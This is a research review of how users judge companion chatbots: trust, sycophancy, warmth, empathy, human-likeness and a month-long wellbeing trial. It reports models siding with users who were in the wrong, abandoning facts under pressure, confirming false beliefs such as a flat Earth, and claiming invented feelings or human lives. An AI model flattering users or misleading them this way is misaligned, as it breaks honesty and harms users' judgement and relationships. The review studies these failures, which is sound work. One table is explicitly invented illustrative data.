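These three measures can rank chatbots differently. Researchers also mean different things by trust. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) used one scale for whether users find a chatbot reliable and well informed, and another that covers, among other things, whether they would feel a loss if they could no longer use it. A person could feel that loss even if the chatbot regularly misled them.

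### Five things to check

Much of a companion's trustworthiness depends on conduct that someone can check. The table lists five aspects of this conduct, with an example of a fault in each.

| Part | Example of a fault | What a rater can see in a short transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful claims | The chatbot says the user's colleagues left them out on purpose | Errors the rater already knows about, or that contradict the transcript |
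| Honesty about being an AI | It says the same thing happened at its first job | Nearly always visible, if the rater knows an AI wrote the reply |
| Candour when the user is wrong | It agrees that a friend who forgot a birthday deserves to be cut off | Whether the chatbot agreed, but often not whether the user was wrong |
| Keeping confidences | It promises that nobody else can read the chat, although the operator's staff can | The promise, but not what happens to the chat |
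| Respect for other relationships | It tells the user they don't need anyone else | An open remark, but not weeks of mild discouragement |

Candour is hard to judge because the rater usually hears only the user's side of the story. If a user complains that their sister is selfish and the chatbot agrees, the rater can't check the complaint against the sister's account.

Whether a companion keeps secrets is even harder for raters to judge. Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, point out that people may tell more to an AI they think of as a friend, although the information goes to the company that runs it. Raters can't tell from a transcript what happens to that information, because finding out requires reading the operator's data policy and checking that the operator follows it. Raters' limited view may also help explain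 why 65% of HUMAINE's participants called a tie on trust.

### Telling users they are right

Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts describing disputes in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

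Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these disputes and read a single reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that took one of these two approaches. The table shows how much higher or lower average ratings on seven-point scales were in the group that got the endorsing replies.

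| Rating | Imagined dispute, varying tone | Imagined dispute, varying named source | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
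| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who got endorsing replies had more trust in the adviser, including in its integrity, and some called it "objective" or "honest." They were also less willing to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read critical replies.

The imagined disputes are better evidence that people can trust the less trustworthy adviser more, because many outside readers had already judged the person in the dispute to be in the wrong. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been right. The researchers had set up one chatbot to take the user's side and the other to criticise, so neither chatbot's verdict depended much on what had happened. The live chat shows that people trust a chatbot that sides with them, but not that the critical chatbot deserved more trust.

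The published version adds a second experiment with imagined disputes to the two experiments in Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint. In it, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply. Those participants rated the reply higher for quality and trust, but endorsement influenced people's judgments about as much regardless of who or what they thought had written it.

Each participant rated only one kind of reply, so these ratings aren't pairwise choices, but those from the live chat can be roughly converted. The reported margin of error there implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. With a gap of 0.46 points between the average ratings, a randomly chosen rating of the endorsing chatbot would be higher than one of the critical chatbot about 59% of the time. The figure could be quite different in a side-by-side test, since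 a rater who sees both replies may notice that one simply takes the user's side.

The experiments also compared only endorsement and disapproval, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read neutral replies as endorsement. The candid lunch reply neither endorses nor disapproves, so these experiments don't show how it would compare with flattery.

### Disagreement costs trust, but extra flattery may not earn it

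Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini with no system prompt, to three prompted versions of the same model. They told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, the soft sycophantic version to be supportive and criticise gently, and the hard sycophantic version to agree even if that meant getting facts wrong.

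Automated tests confirmed that the versions behaved very differently. The table shows how often three of them agreed with opinions a user had stated, and how often they answered questions about common misconceptions accurately while a user kept pushing for a different answer.

| Version | Agreed with the user's opinion | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No added prompt | 71.7% | 59.6% |
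| Hard sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Next, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one version of the chatbot. Another 198 each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the version with no added prompt. They did not rate the two sycophantic versions significantly higher than the version with no added prompt.

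People therefore trusted the most accurate version less, but there was no sign that they rewarded extra flattery. The second result is weaker because, with only about 50 users per version in each study, the researchers could easily have missed a difference as small as the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chat. The tasks also gave participants little chance to notice errors, because a question about the four-day week has no agreed answer. Someone who had asked the hard sycophantic version about a medicine, and later learned that the answer was wrong, might have rated it much less trustworthy.

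*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) gives stronger evidence that too much flattery can reduce trust. People rated replies to personal and work conflicts that spanned five levels of validation: critical, neutral, affirmative, sycophantic and hyper-sycophantic. Trust rose from the critical replies to the neutral or affirmative ones, then fell with the sycophantic ones. Perceived competence followed a similar pattern.

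This result is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' finding that people trust endorsing replies more. If people trust moderately supportive replies most, they can trust an endorsing reply more than a harsh one but less than a kind reply that doesn't take sides. A preference test that compares a flattering companion only with a blunt one will therefore make flattery look better than it is, so the test should also include a companion that is both warm and candid.

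### When compliments make agreement look fake

Sun and Wang studied friendliness and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with one of four versions of a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The chatbot either praised the user or kept a neutral tone, and either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. Participants then rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, from 1 to 7.

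| | Shifted towards the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Kept a neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot seemed more authentic if it kept presenting both sides when it praised the user, but if it agreed when its tone was neutral. Each average has a standard error of about 0.2, so neither gap is convincing alone, but the difference between the two gaps is statistically significant (p = 0.033).

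Sun and Wang connect this contrast to trust by showing that people who found the chatbot more authentic also trusted it more. They don't report whether the trust ratings reversed in the same way. But agreement also made people less irritated, and praise made the chatbot seem more like a social partner, and both effects were associated with higher trust. So the study doesn't show whether the version that both praised and agreed lost trust overall.

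Participants' comments help explain the contrast. Among those who used the version that praised and agreed, 26 were sceptical, and one compared it to a "yes man." But one participant who used the version that agreed in a neutral tone thought it had done so because "I was making good points." The researchers had told the chatbot to agree with any opinion, so this participant had missed the sycophancy. Raters may be good at spotting effusive sycophancy but poor at spotting it in a neutral tone, where it could do more harm because it looks like an independent opinion.

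The subject, self-driving cars, was also fairly impersonal. Someone who wants reassurance after a bad day may be slower to distrust praise than someone debating that subject.

### People who choose the challenging companion

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) includes an experiment closer to a preference test, because the same people tried every option. The 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was the choice of 54.6% of them, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance.

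That is a clear lead, though 45.4% of participants still chose one of the other two. People who picked the sycophantic AI were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice. Many participants seem to have understood what their chosen AI offered, and they wanted different things.

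The reasons people gave suggest also asking which AI's advice they would rely on, because some who enjoyed the sycophantic AI might have named a different one.

### Training a model to be warm

The previous experiments varied how much a chatbot agrees with its user. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, varied only the tone they trained models to use, then measured accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations with people to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, on the rewritten replies.

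Ibrahim and colleagues tested the original and warm models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. On average, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so anyone who reads only that may expect a larger average effect.

The gap between the original and warm models grew when the researchers added the kinds of personal statements people make to companion chatbots. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model kindly corrects them, while the warm model says sorry and agrees that the Earth is flat.

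| What the user's message included | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| The question only | 7.4 points |
| The question and an emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 points |
| The question and sadness in particular | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

Further tests made other explanations less likely. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training hadn't simply damaged them. The warm models gave shorter replies, but a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals', depending on the model and the test.

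When Ibrahim and colleagues used system prompts instead of training to make three models warmer, accuracy sometimes fell too, though less consistently. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama, both when the user stated a false belief. A companion prompt such as "Reply as a caring friend would" could therefore win a preference test and also make the chatbot more likely to confirm a user's mistakes, and raters who don't know the facts wouldn't notice.

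The published study confirms the main result of Ibrahim and colleagues' 2025 preprint and adds GPT-4o to the tests of cold training and prompting. The same team did both, so it isn't an independent replication, and the models date from 2024. Raters confirmed that the warm models sounded warmer, but the researchers didn't ask people which model they preferred. The study shows that warmth can reduce accuracy, but we can only infer that people prefer the less accurate companion by combining this result with other experiments.

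Developers may also be able to avoid the trade-off. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. The models in their study learned warmth from general conversations that weren't chosen to teach honest disagreement.

### What earns trust ratings

Kadambi and colleagues tested which qualities raise perceived trust. They recruited 115 people, mostly young adults (average age 21), to chat with Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers used prompts to set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the other 57, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way.

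Each participant talked about one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, and tried all nine combinations of the two qualities. They rated each combination after two exchanges. The table shows how trust changed on a seven-point scale.

| Quality | From minimal to medium | From medium to maximal |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +1.97 | +0.34 |
| Warmth | +0.54 | No significant change |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.53 | No significant change |
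| Affective empathy | No significant change | No significant change |

Over the full range, competence raised trust about four times as much as warmth did, which is some reassurance that people don't trust a chatbot just for being nice. But the size of that difference depends on how bad the least competent version was, since almost anyone would distrust a chatbot that gave unhelpful or incoherent answers. Two good companions are more likely to differ as the medium and maximal versions did, and going from medium to maximal competence raised trust by only a third of a point.

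The result for empathy suggests that two kinds of comforting reply affect trust differently. A reply such as "Being left out again sounds lonely" shows that the chatbot has worked out how the user feels, which seems to increase trust somewhat. In "I feel so sad for you too", the chatbot says it shares the feeling, and claims like that had no measurable effect on trust in this study. They may also be dishonest, because the chatbot may have no such feeling.

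The ratings tracked visible competence. Kadambi and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were true, and a fluent reply that confidently states something false can look as competent as a correct one.

### INTIMA

Researchers can also measure a companion's conduct without asking raters what they like. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) present 368 messages that a user might send to a chatbot they have become close to. They picked out 53 detailed Reddit posts about AI companionship and noted the behaviours people described, such as naming the AI, preferring it to people or using it as therapy. Three language models then wrote messages expressing each of 31 such behaviours.

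The chatbot under test answers every message once. Another model, Qwen-3, then rates each answer as low, medium or high on eight traits.

| Companionship-reinforcing | Boundary-keeping |
|---|---|
| Agreeing with or validating the user without nuance | Encouraging the user to talk to other people |
| Expressing human-like feelings or experiences | Saying that it can't replace a professional |
| Keeping the user talking longer than needed | Mentioning its limits as a program |
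| Presenting itself as better than human company | Declining to take on a human role |

By these definitions, "You've always got me" would probably score as companionship-reinforcing. "Is there someone you could ask to lunch tomorrow?" would score as boundary-keeping, because it encourages contact with someone else.

All four models in the first study showed more companionship-reinforcing than boundary-keeping behaviour, with Gemma-3 furthest in that direction and Phi-4 least. The models also kept different boundaries, which a single overall score would hide. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to decline a human role when users wrote about love or friendship with the AI, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries when they wrote about grief, loneliness or mental health, where o3-mini set more.

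INTIMA covers three of the five parts of trustworthiness to some extent: honesty about being an AI, candour, and respect for other relationships. None of its labels covers whether the chatbot keeps confidences, and it doesn't check facts. It uses single messages, so it can't detect a companion that becomes possessive over several weeks. Longer answers also tend to show more of every trait, which makes a talkative chatbot hard to compare with a terse one.

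The scores also don't show whether a user is better or worse off. A follow-up question can be scored as an attempt to keep the user talking, but a lonely person may need someone to ask what happened. Repeated reminders to see a professional could put someone off confiding in anyone. One AI model assigns all the labels, so how it identifies excessive agreement affects every score.

INTIMA is most useful alongside a preference test of the same chatbots. In a 2026 conference presentation, Kaffee and colleagues report that GPT5-mini keeps stronger boundaries than the earlier o4-mini, but that users criticise it as "colder." They give no figures for the complaints, so this is only a hint that preference and boundaries can conflict. A developer could check for this conflict directly by running both tests on each new prompt. If a prompt wins more votes but its boundary scores fall, the developer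 should, before releasing it, read the conversations where both happened.

### A test with planted faults

Preference tests and conduct tests can show that the more popular companion also has more faults, but not that raters prefer it because of those faults. To test whether they do, researchers can add one fault to a sound reply and ask raters which version they prefer.

The flattering and candid lunch replies won't work for this because they differ in too many ways. One has more praise, and only the other asks a question. A better pair differs in a single sentence. The sound version is the candid reply. The faulty version replaces "I can't tell what the others were thinking, and it may not have been about you" with a claim that the chatbot has no way of knowing:

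"I'm so sorry. Being left out again sounds lonely. They knew what they were doing, and it reflects more on them than on you. Is there someone you could ask to lunch tomorrow?"

The two versions are the same length and offer the same sympathy and suggestion. Before the test, a few people who won't be raters should confirm that the planted sentence is a fault and that the edit introduced no other problem.

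The researchers then write two versions of the conversation. In one, the user says only that everyone went to lunch without them. In the other, the user has already mentioned that their phone was off all morning and that colleagues usually arrange lunch in a group chat. These details give an innocent explanation, so a careful rater can see that the chatbot has no basis for its claim.

Half of the raters answer "Which chatbot would you rather talk to?" and the other half answer "Which chatbot would you rely on to tell you the truth?" The raters are split because someone who has just picked a favourite may name the same one as more truthful to be consistent. A "can't tell" button keeps guesses about trust out of the count. The raters shouldn't know that one reply contains a fault, because they would look for it.

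These are invented results for 800 raters, each of whom answers one question about one version of the conversation.

| Conversation | Question | Faulty reply | Sound reply | Can't tell | Faulty reply's win rate without "can't tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone not mentioned | Rather talk to | 104 | 76 | 20 | 58% |
| Phone not mentioned | Rely on for the truth | 70 | 60 | 70 | 54% |
| Phone mentioned | Rather talk to | 84 | 96 | 20 | 47% |
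| Phone mentioned | Rely on for the truth | 45 | 115 | 40 | 28% |

In these made-up figures, more raters prefer the faulty reply when the phone isn't mentioned, by a margin that chance would produce about 4% of the time. They don't favour either reply on trust, and over a third can't tell which is more trustworthy. Once the conversation includes the phone, trust shifts strongly to the sound reply. Preference shifts much less, and the sound reply's small lead could be due to chance. Raters in this example can detect the fault when the situation reveals it, but many would still be happy to talk to the chatbot that made it.

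If raters trusted the faulty reply more even with the phone in the conversation, they would be missing the fault or treating loyalty as honesty, and their written reasons could show which. If the faulty reply lost on both questions, ordinary preference votes would already discourage this fault, at least when raters can see the evidence.

A full test would need many situations and should also include pairs with a harmless edit, such as "It may not have been about you at all, and I can't tell what they were thinking." If raters prefer the original wording to a harmless edit 55% of the time, the researchers should compare the faulty reply's win rate with 45% rather than 50%.

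The same method works for the other parts of trustworthiness, though raters need different information for each. To test honesty about being an AI, researchers could add a made-up memory of being left out at school. To test how the companion handles confidences, they could add "Nobody else can ever read this" and show half of the raters a data policy that contradicts it. Testing respect for the user's other relationships requires several conversations from different days, with one version of the companion giving the user a small reason to stay in each time. People form attachments over weeks of use, so raters who read those conversations in ten minutes may still react differently from the user.

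Tests with planted faults also don't measure how often companion chatbots make these mistakes on their own. Even if replies with a fault win 58% of votes, the fault matters far less if a chatbot makes it once in ten thousand replies than if it makes it every evening. Researchers can estimate the frequency by running the chatbot on many situations where the facts are known and having people check its replies against those facts.

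## Whether preference tracks empathy, human-likeness and lasting benefit

Raters may prefer one companion chatbot to another because it seems more empathetic or more like a person. A developer may also hope that the chatbot's users will be less lonely after a month. Researchers have mostly measured these things in separate studies, and a chatbot that does well on one can do poorly on another.

### Empathy on the page

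*HEART* compares people and language models as writers of emotional support. Its 300 conversations come from ESConv, a collection of chats in which one crowd worker described a problem and another, with brief training, offered support. The researchers stopped each conversation at a difficult moment, and in 20 of them they rewrote the user's messages to sound angry or resistant. Sixteen models and three people then each wrote the next reply. The human writers came from a pool of 12 crowd workers and clinicians, who had to keep to three sentences and could not use AI.

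Raters compared two replies without being told the source of either, and marked on a five-point preference scale which one best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way. The results section reports 15 raters per comparison, but the methods section describes a pool of 15 people, five of whom judged each pair. Five seems more likely, because the paper also mentions five raters when discussing their disagreements.

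Raters preferred the models' replies in 46.8% of comparisons and the human replies in 35.8%, with 17.4% ties, but these averages combine strong models with weak ones. The table shows how often AI judges preferred replies from some of the sources.

| Source of the reply | Comparisons won |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.9% |
| Polaris 4.0 | 80.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 69.6% |
| Best of the three human replies | 53.0% |
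| GPT-4o | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.8% |
| Original ESConv supporters | 11.2% |

Eight models won more often than the best human replies. One of them, Polaris 4.0, is a product of Hippocratic AI, whose staff co-wrote the paper. The original supporters came last, but they had typed their replies during a live chat. A short or clumsy reply can read poorly even if it helped the person who received it.

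The Fleiss' kappa of 0.673 in *HEART* measures how far raters agreed on which reply was better, though it appears in a sentence about the consistency of the human replies and could be mistaken for a measure of the writers. The paper's other figures fit this reading. Raters gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. If they called ties in 17.4% of judgments and split the rest evenly between the left-hand and right-hand replies, they would agree by chance about 37% of the time, which gives a kappa of (0.795 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.67.

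That agreement is far higher than the 0.139 in *CounselPlex*, perhaps because raters agree easily when comparing a reply from GPT-5 with one from a weak model. High agreement doesn't show that the winning replies were more empathetic, since raters would also agree if they all liked the same polished style.

Some results suggest that style mattered. The researchers sorted the replies by 15 support strategies and found that human writers used a wider mix, while models relied more on a few, such as reassurance and acknowledgment. With angry or resistant users, the human writers more often named the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat their reassurance. The strongest models only matched the average human in those conversations, though 20 conversations are too few to be conclusive.

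Because raters were asked to choose the more natural and empathic reply, their votes can't show whether people prefer empathetic companions. Researchers could instead ask some raters which chatbot they would rather talk to and others which one understood the user better.

Evaluators could also have users write down how they feel before reading any replies. If the user whose colleagues went to lunch without them felt embarrassed rather than lonely, the reply "Being left out again sounds lonely" would be kind but slightly wrong, and only that user could tell.

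Other studies have found that people rate AI-written support highly. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people read descriptions of personal experiences and compared replies. They preferred the AI's replies, even to those from trained crisis responders. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) ran two experiments with 1,141 participants in total, who rated a language model's relationship advice higher than human advice for overall quality, understanding and the wish to help. In both studies, people judged support they hadn't asked for.

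### What makes a chatbot seem human

Hasan and colleagues tried to train a model to seem more human in conversation. They started with transcripts of Turing tests, in which a judge talks to a person and an AI and guesses which is which. They used these to derive a formula that scores a conversation on 16 traits. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on pairs of conversations to favour the higher-scoring one in each pair.

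In the human test, 69 people played doctors and chatted with two unnamed chatbots that both played the same patient. They rated which one was more human on a scale from "Certainly A" to "Certainly B", with a tie in the middle. Each person made five comparisons, and 326 remained after the researchers removed corrupt data. A "certainly" answer counted as a full win, a "likely" answer as three-quarters of a win and a tie as half a win.

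| Model | Comparisons | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to seem human | 227 | 61.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 207 | 53.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 218 | 34.3% |

Each win rate combines results against both other models, so the table doesn't show how the trained version did against the original. The counts imply that the two were compared 108 times, and the reported Elo ratings imply that the trained version would win about 55% of the time. A lead that small could be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that both versions of Qwen seemed more human than GPT-4o-mini.

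Afterwards, 55 participants described how they had decided. They mentioned natural conversation (24), brevity (22), signs of AI such as long dashes (18), and excessive politeness or formality (17). Some went by gut feeling (14), casual language (12), or imperfections such as filler words (11).

Meeting these criteria doesn't necessarily make a chatbot a good companion. The training formula adds points for sometimes showing impatience and ending a chat quickly, and subtracts them for natural follow-up questions. Hasan and colleagues caution that the weights reflect one set of Turing tests and aren't a universal measure of human-likeness. A chatbot that offered brief sympathy and then left might seem very human to a lonely user, who would probably still rather be asked what happened.

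The test also reversed the usual roles, since the chatbot had the problem and the person was the professional. Participants never said which chatbot they liked. The result is useful evidence about what seems human in a short chat, but it doesn't show whether people want a companion like that.

### When people know who is replying

Users of a companion app know they are talking to an AI, but raters in a blind test may not know whether a person or an AI wrote a reply. When Wenger and colleagues told people the source, people chose comfort from a human more often but rated the AI's messages higher. The table shows the results of their four experiments.

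| Situations | Participants | Who wrote the human replies | Chose the human | AI's lead in ratings, on a seven-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined suffering | 152 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined suffering | 196 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 |
| Imagined good and bad events | 195 | Selected writers, including crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.18 |
| Participants' own experiences | 148 | Paid online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

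The last column shows leads in overall quality for the first experiment and in empathy for the others. The preference for a human was moderate, and in two of the experiments about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time.

The AI's lead was much smaller when better writers supplied the human replies, so its large leads in the first two experiments partly reflect the skill of the human writers. Participants also rated only the replies they had chosen to receive. Someone who chose the AI to respond about a sprained ankle and a human to respond about a parent's death would have rated the two sources on very different tasks.

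Participants even thought the AI had put in more effort, although Wenger and colleagues note that participants may have answered as if the AI were a person. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Joshua Wenger suggests that AI empathy may be most valuable when no human is available. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review, similarly finds that people rate AI-written text as more empathetic but rate it lower when they believe an AI wrote it, and that they still prefer empathy from humans.

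### Closeness to a partner who doesn't exist

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) measured how close people felt to a new conversation partner. In the study, 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to a series of questions. Some answered small-talk questions, while others answered more personal ones, such as what they valued most in a friendship.

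The students thought the exchange was live, but the researchers had collected the partners' answers in advance. Half of the answers to each set of questions came from six real people. The other half came from PaLM 2, a Google model, which generated six fictional students and their answers. Participants then rated closeness by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles with different degrees of overlap.

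| Conversation and label | Answers from people | Answers from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small talk, labelled human | 4.33 | 3.82 |
| Personal questions, labelled human | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Personal questions, labelled AI | About 3.7 | About 3.7 |

The figures in the last row follow from the study's overall averages. When students thought their partner was human, the AI's answers to personal questions made them feel significantly closer than real people's answers did. For small talk, the difference could be due to chance. For personal questions, an AI label lowered average closeness from 4.17 to 3.72, whoever had written the answers. Students who thought they were talking to an AI also wrote less, averaging 182 words instead of 198.

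The study shows that an AI label reduces closeness, but not that it removes the AI's advantage over humans. The paper's full title says that the AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", and in the table the AI's lead almost vanishes under an AI label. But a direct test of whether the label changed that lead was not significant (p = 0.155).

That advantage also seems to come partly from made-up personal details. PaLM 2's answers revealed more about the feelings and relationships of the student it invented than the real people's answers revealed about their own, and students felt closer to partners who revealed more. With only six partners of each kind, other differences between them could also have contributed. A companion that is honest about being an AI can't present an invented human life as its own.

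### What blind tests leave out

Knowing that an AI wrote both replies could change which one people prefer, if an AI label makes some kinds of reply less appealing than others. Harvard's D3 Institute describes an experiment in which people read AI-written messages that emphasised different parts of empathy. People rated messages that showed understanding almost the same whether they thought a human or an AI had written them, but they found messages that expressed shared feelings or care more empathetic if they thought a human had written them.

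Raters who assume a person could have written the replies may overrate claims of feeling such as "I feel so sad for you too." The lonely user knows the replies come from a chatbot and might prefer "Being left out again sounds lonely."

Researchers can avoid this problem by telling raters that both replies come from AI systems, without revealing which system wrote which. Labels don't always reverse a preference, though. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study, people still preferred the AI's replies when they knew who had written them.

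Telling raters that both replies are from AI doesn't show whether users would rather hear from a person. To test that, researchers have to offer a human as one of the options and label both honestly. Harvard's D3 Institute also reports that people would wait "a substantial amount of time" for a human response. Comparing two instant replies can't measure that willingness to wait.

### Four weeks with steered models

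In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how people's feelings about a chatbot change over a month. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how much they sought a relationship with the user. The most relationship-seeking versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed personal experiences and showed interest in the friendship. The most relationship-avoiding ones were cold and formal.

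The researchers made these versions with a steering vector, a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activity as it writes. They multiplied the list by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A larger positive multiplier strengthens the effect, a negative one reverses it, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. Steering also keeps the chatbot's manner more stable than prompting does when a user asks it to change. In simulated conversations, such requests changed the behaviour of steered models by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about 4 points for prompted models.

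The main trial began with 2,028 UK adults, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one version of the chatbot, and participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and gave half the chatbots a memory of earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started the conversations stayed to the end.

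The table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two relationship-avoiding ones. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Average lead of the relationship-seeking versions | Change during the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | The lead fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | No significant change in the lead |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Sadness rose in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
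| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | The feeling faded in all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at the end, allowing for answers at the start |

The warm, relationship-seeking chatbots' lead in engagement shrank over time. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the formal, relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19.

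People found the moderately relationship-seeking version, with a steering multiplier of 0.5, more engaging than the most relationship-seeking one, and became most attached to it. In an earlier check with 297 people, stronger steering had made the chatbot seem steadily more relationship-seeking, on a score that included human-likeness. So a companion can become less appealing as it becomes more human-like.

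At the end of the four-week trial, participants could spend a little extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did. Kirk and colleagues compared them with a separate group of 1,506 people who had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after one session. But the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

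About 23% of participants grew sadder each week when the conversations ended, even as they liked the chatbot less. The researchers treat this combination as a sign of possible dependency, though it is a trend in people's ratings, not a clinical diagnosis. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one.

### Wellbeing after the month

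Kirk and colleagues also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social connection and general wellbeing before and after the trial, and combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with the relationship-avoiding versions, the relationship-seeking ones made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). The estimated effect on social health was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval −0.02 to 0.10). An average benefit of more than about a tenth of a standard deviation is therefore unlikely.

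Just after a conversation, people felt better with a relationship-seeking version than with a relationship-avoiding one, by 2.5 points, but this gap also shrank. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Their emotional health was about the same as in the one-session group, so Kirk and colleagues suggest that discussing personal matters failed to bring a benefit rather than caused harm.

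The trial is strong evidence that making this chatbot warmer didn't improve wellbeing over four weeks. It is weaker evidence about whether using a chatbot helps at all, because everyone in the main trial used one, and the only comparison with people who hardly used one was not randomised. The participants were also ordinary adults paid to hold short daily conversations, and a very lonely person who had sought out a companion might respond differently.

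### What follows for one-session tests

Participants in the month-long trial each rated only one version, so the results don't give a win rate, but we can estimate one roughly. If individual engagement ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, an 11-point lead would mean that a randomly chosen rating of a relationship-seeking chatbot is higher than one of a relationship-avoiding chatbot about 62% of the time. With a 4-point lead, the figure would be about 55%.

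Based on these figures, a one-session test would pick the same winner as a test after four weeks but greatly overstate the winner's lead. A developer might then accept the drawbacks of a warmer style, such as more sycophancy, for an advantage that mostly fades within a month. If the first-session lead is small, it could even reverse. For example, a user might prefer a companion that says "You've always got me" on the first evening, but a more candid one by the twentieth.

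The wording of the question may matter more after a month than after one session. In the trial, users' sense of engagement faded while their attachment grew, so they may answer "Which chatbot is more engaging?" differently from "Which would you miss more?" Researchers who ask only the second question could mistake attachment for satisfaction.

### A chatbot, a stranger and a journal

To find out whether a companion chatbot reduces loneliness, researchers also need to compare it with other things a lonely person could do. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) did this in a trial with 296 first-semester students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). For two weeks, students texted a randomly chosen fellow first-year, chatted with an AI friend called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal.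 The researchers had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted another person, compared with about 2% among those who used the chatbot or the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The thesis version of the study, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), presents this as initial evidence.

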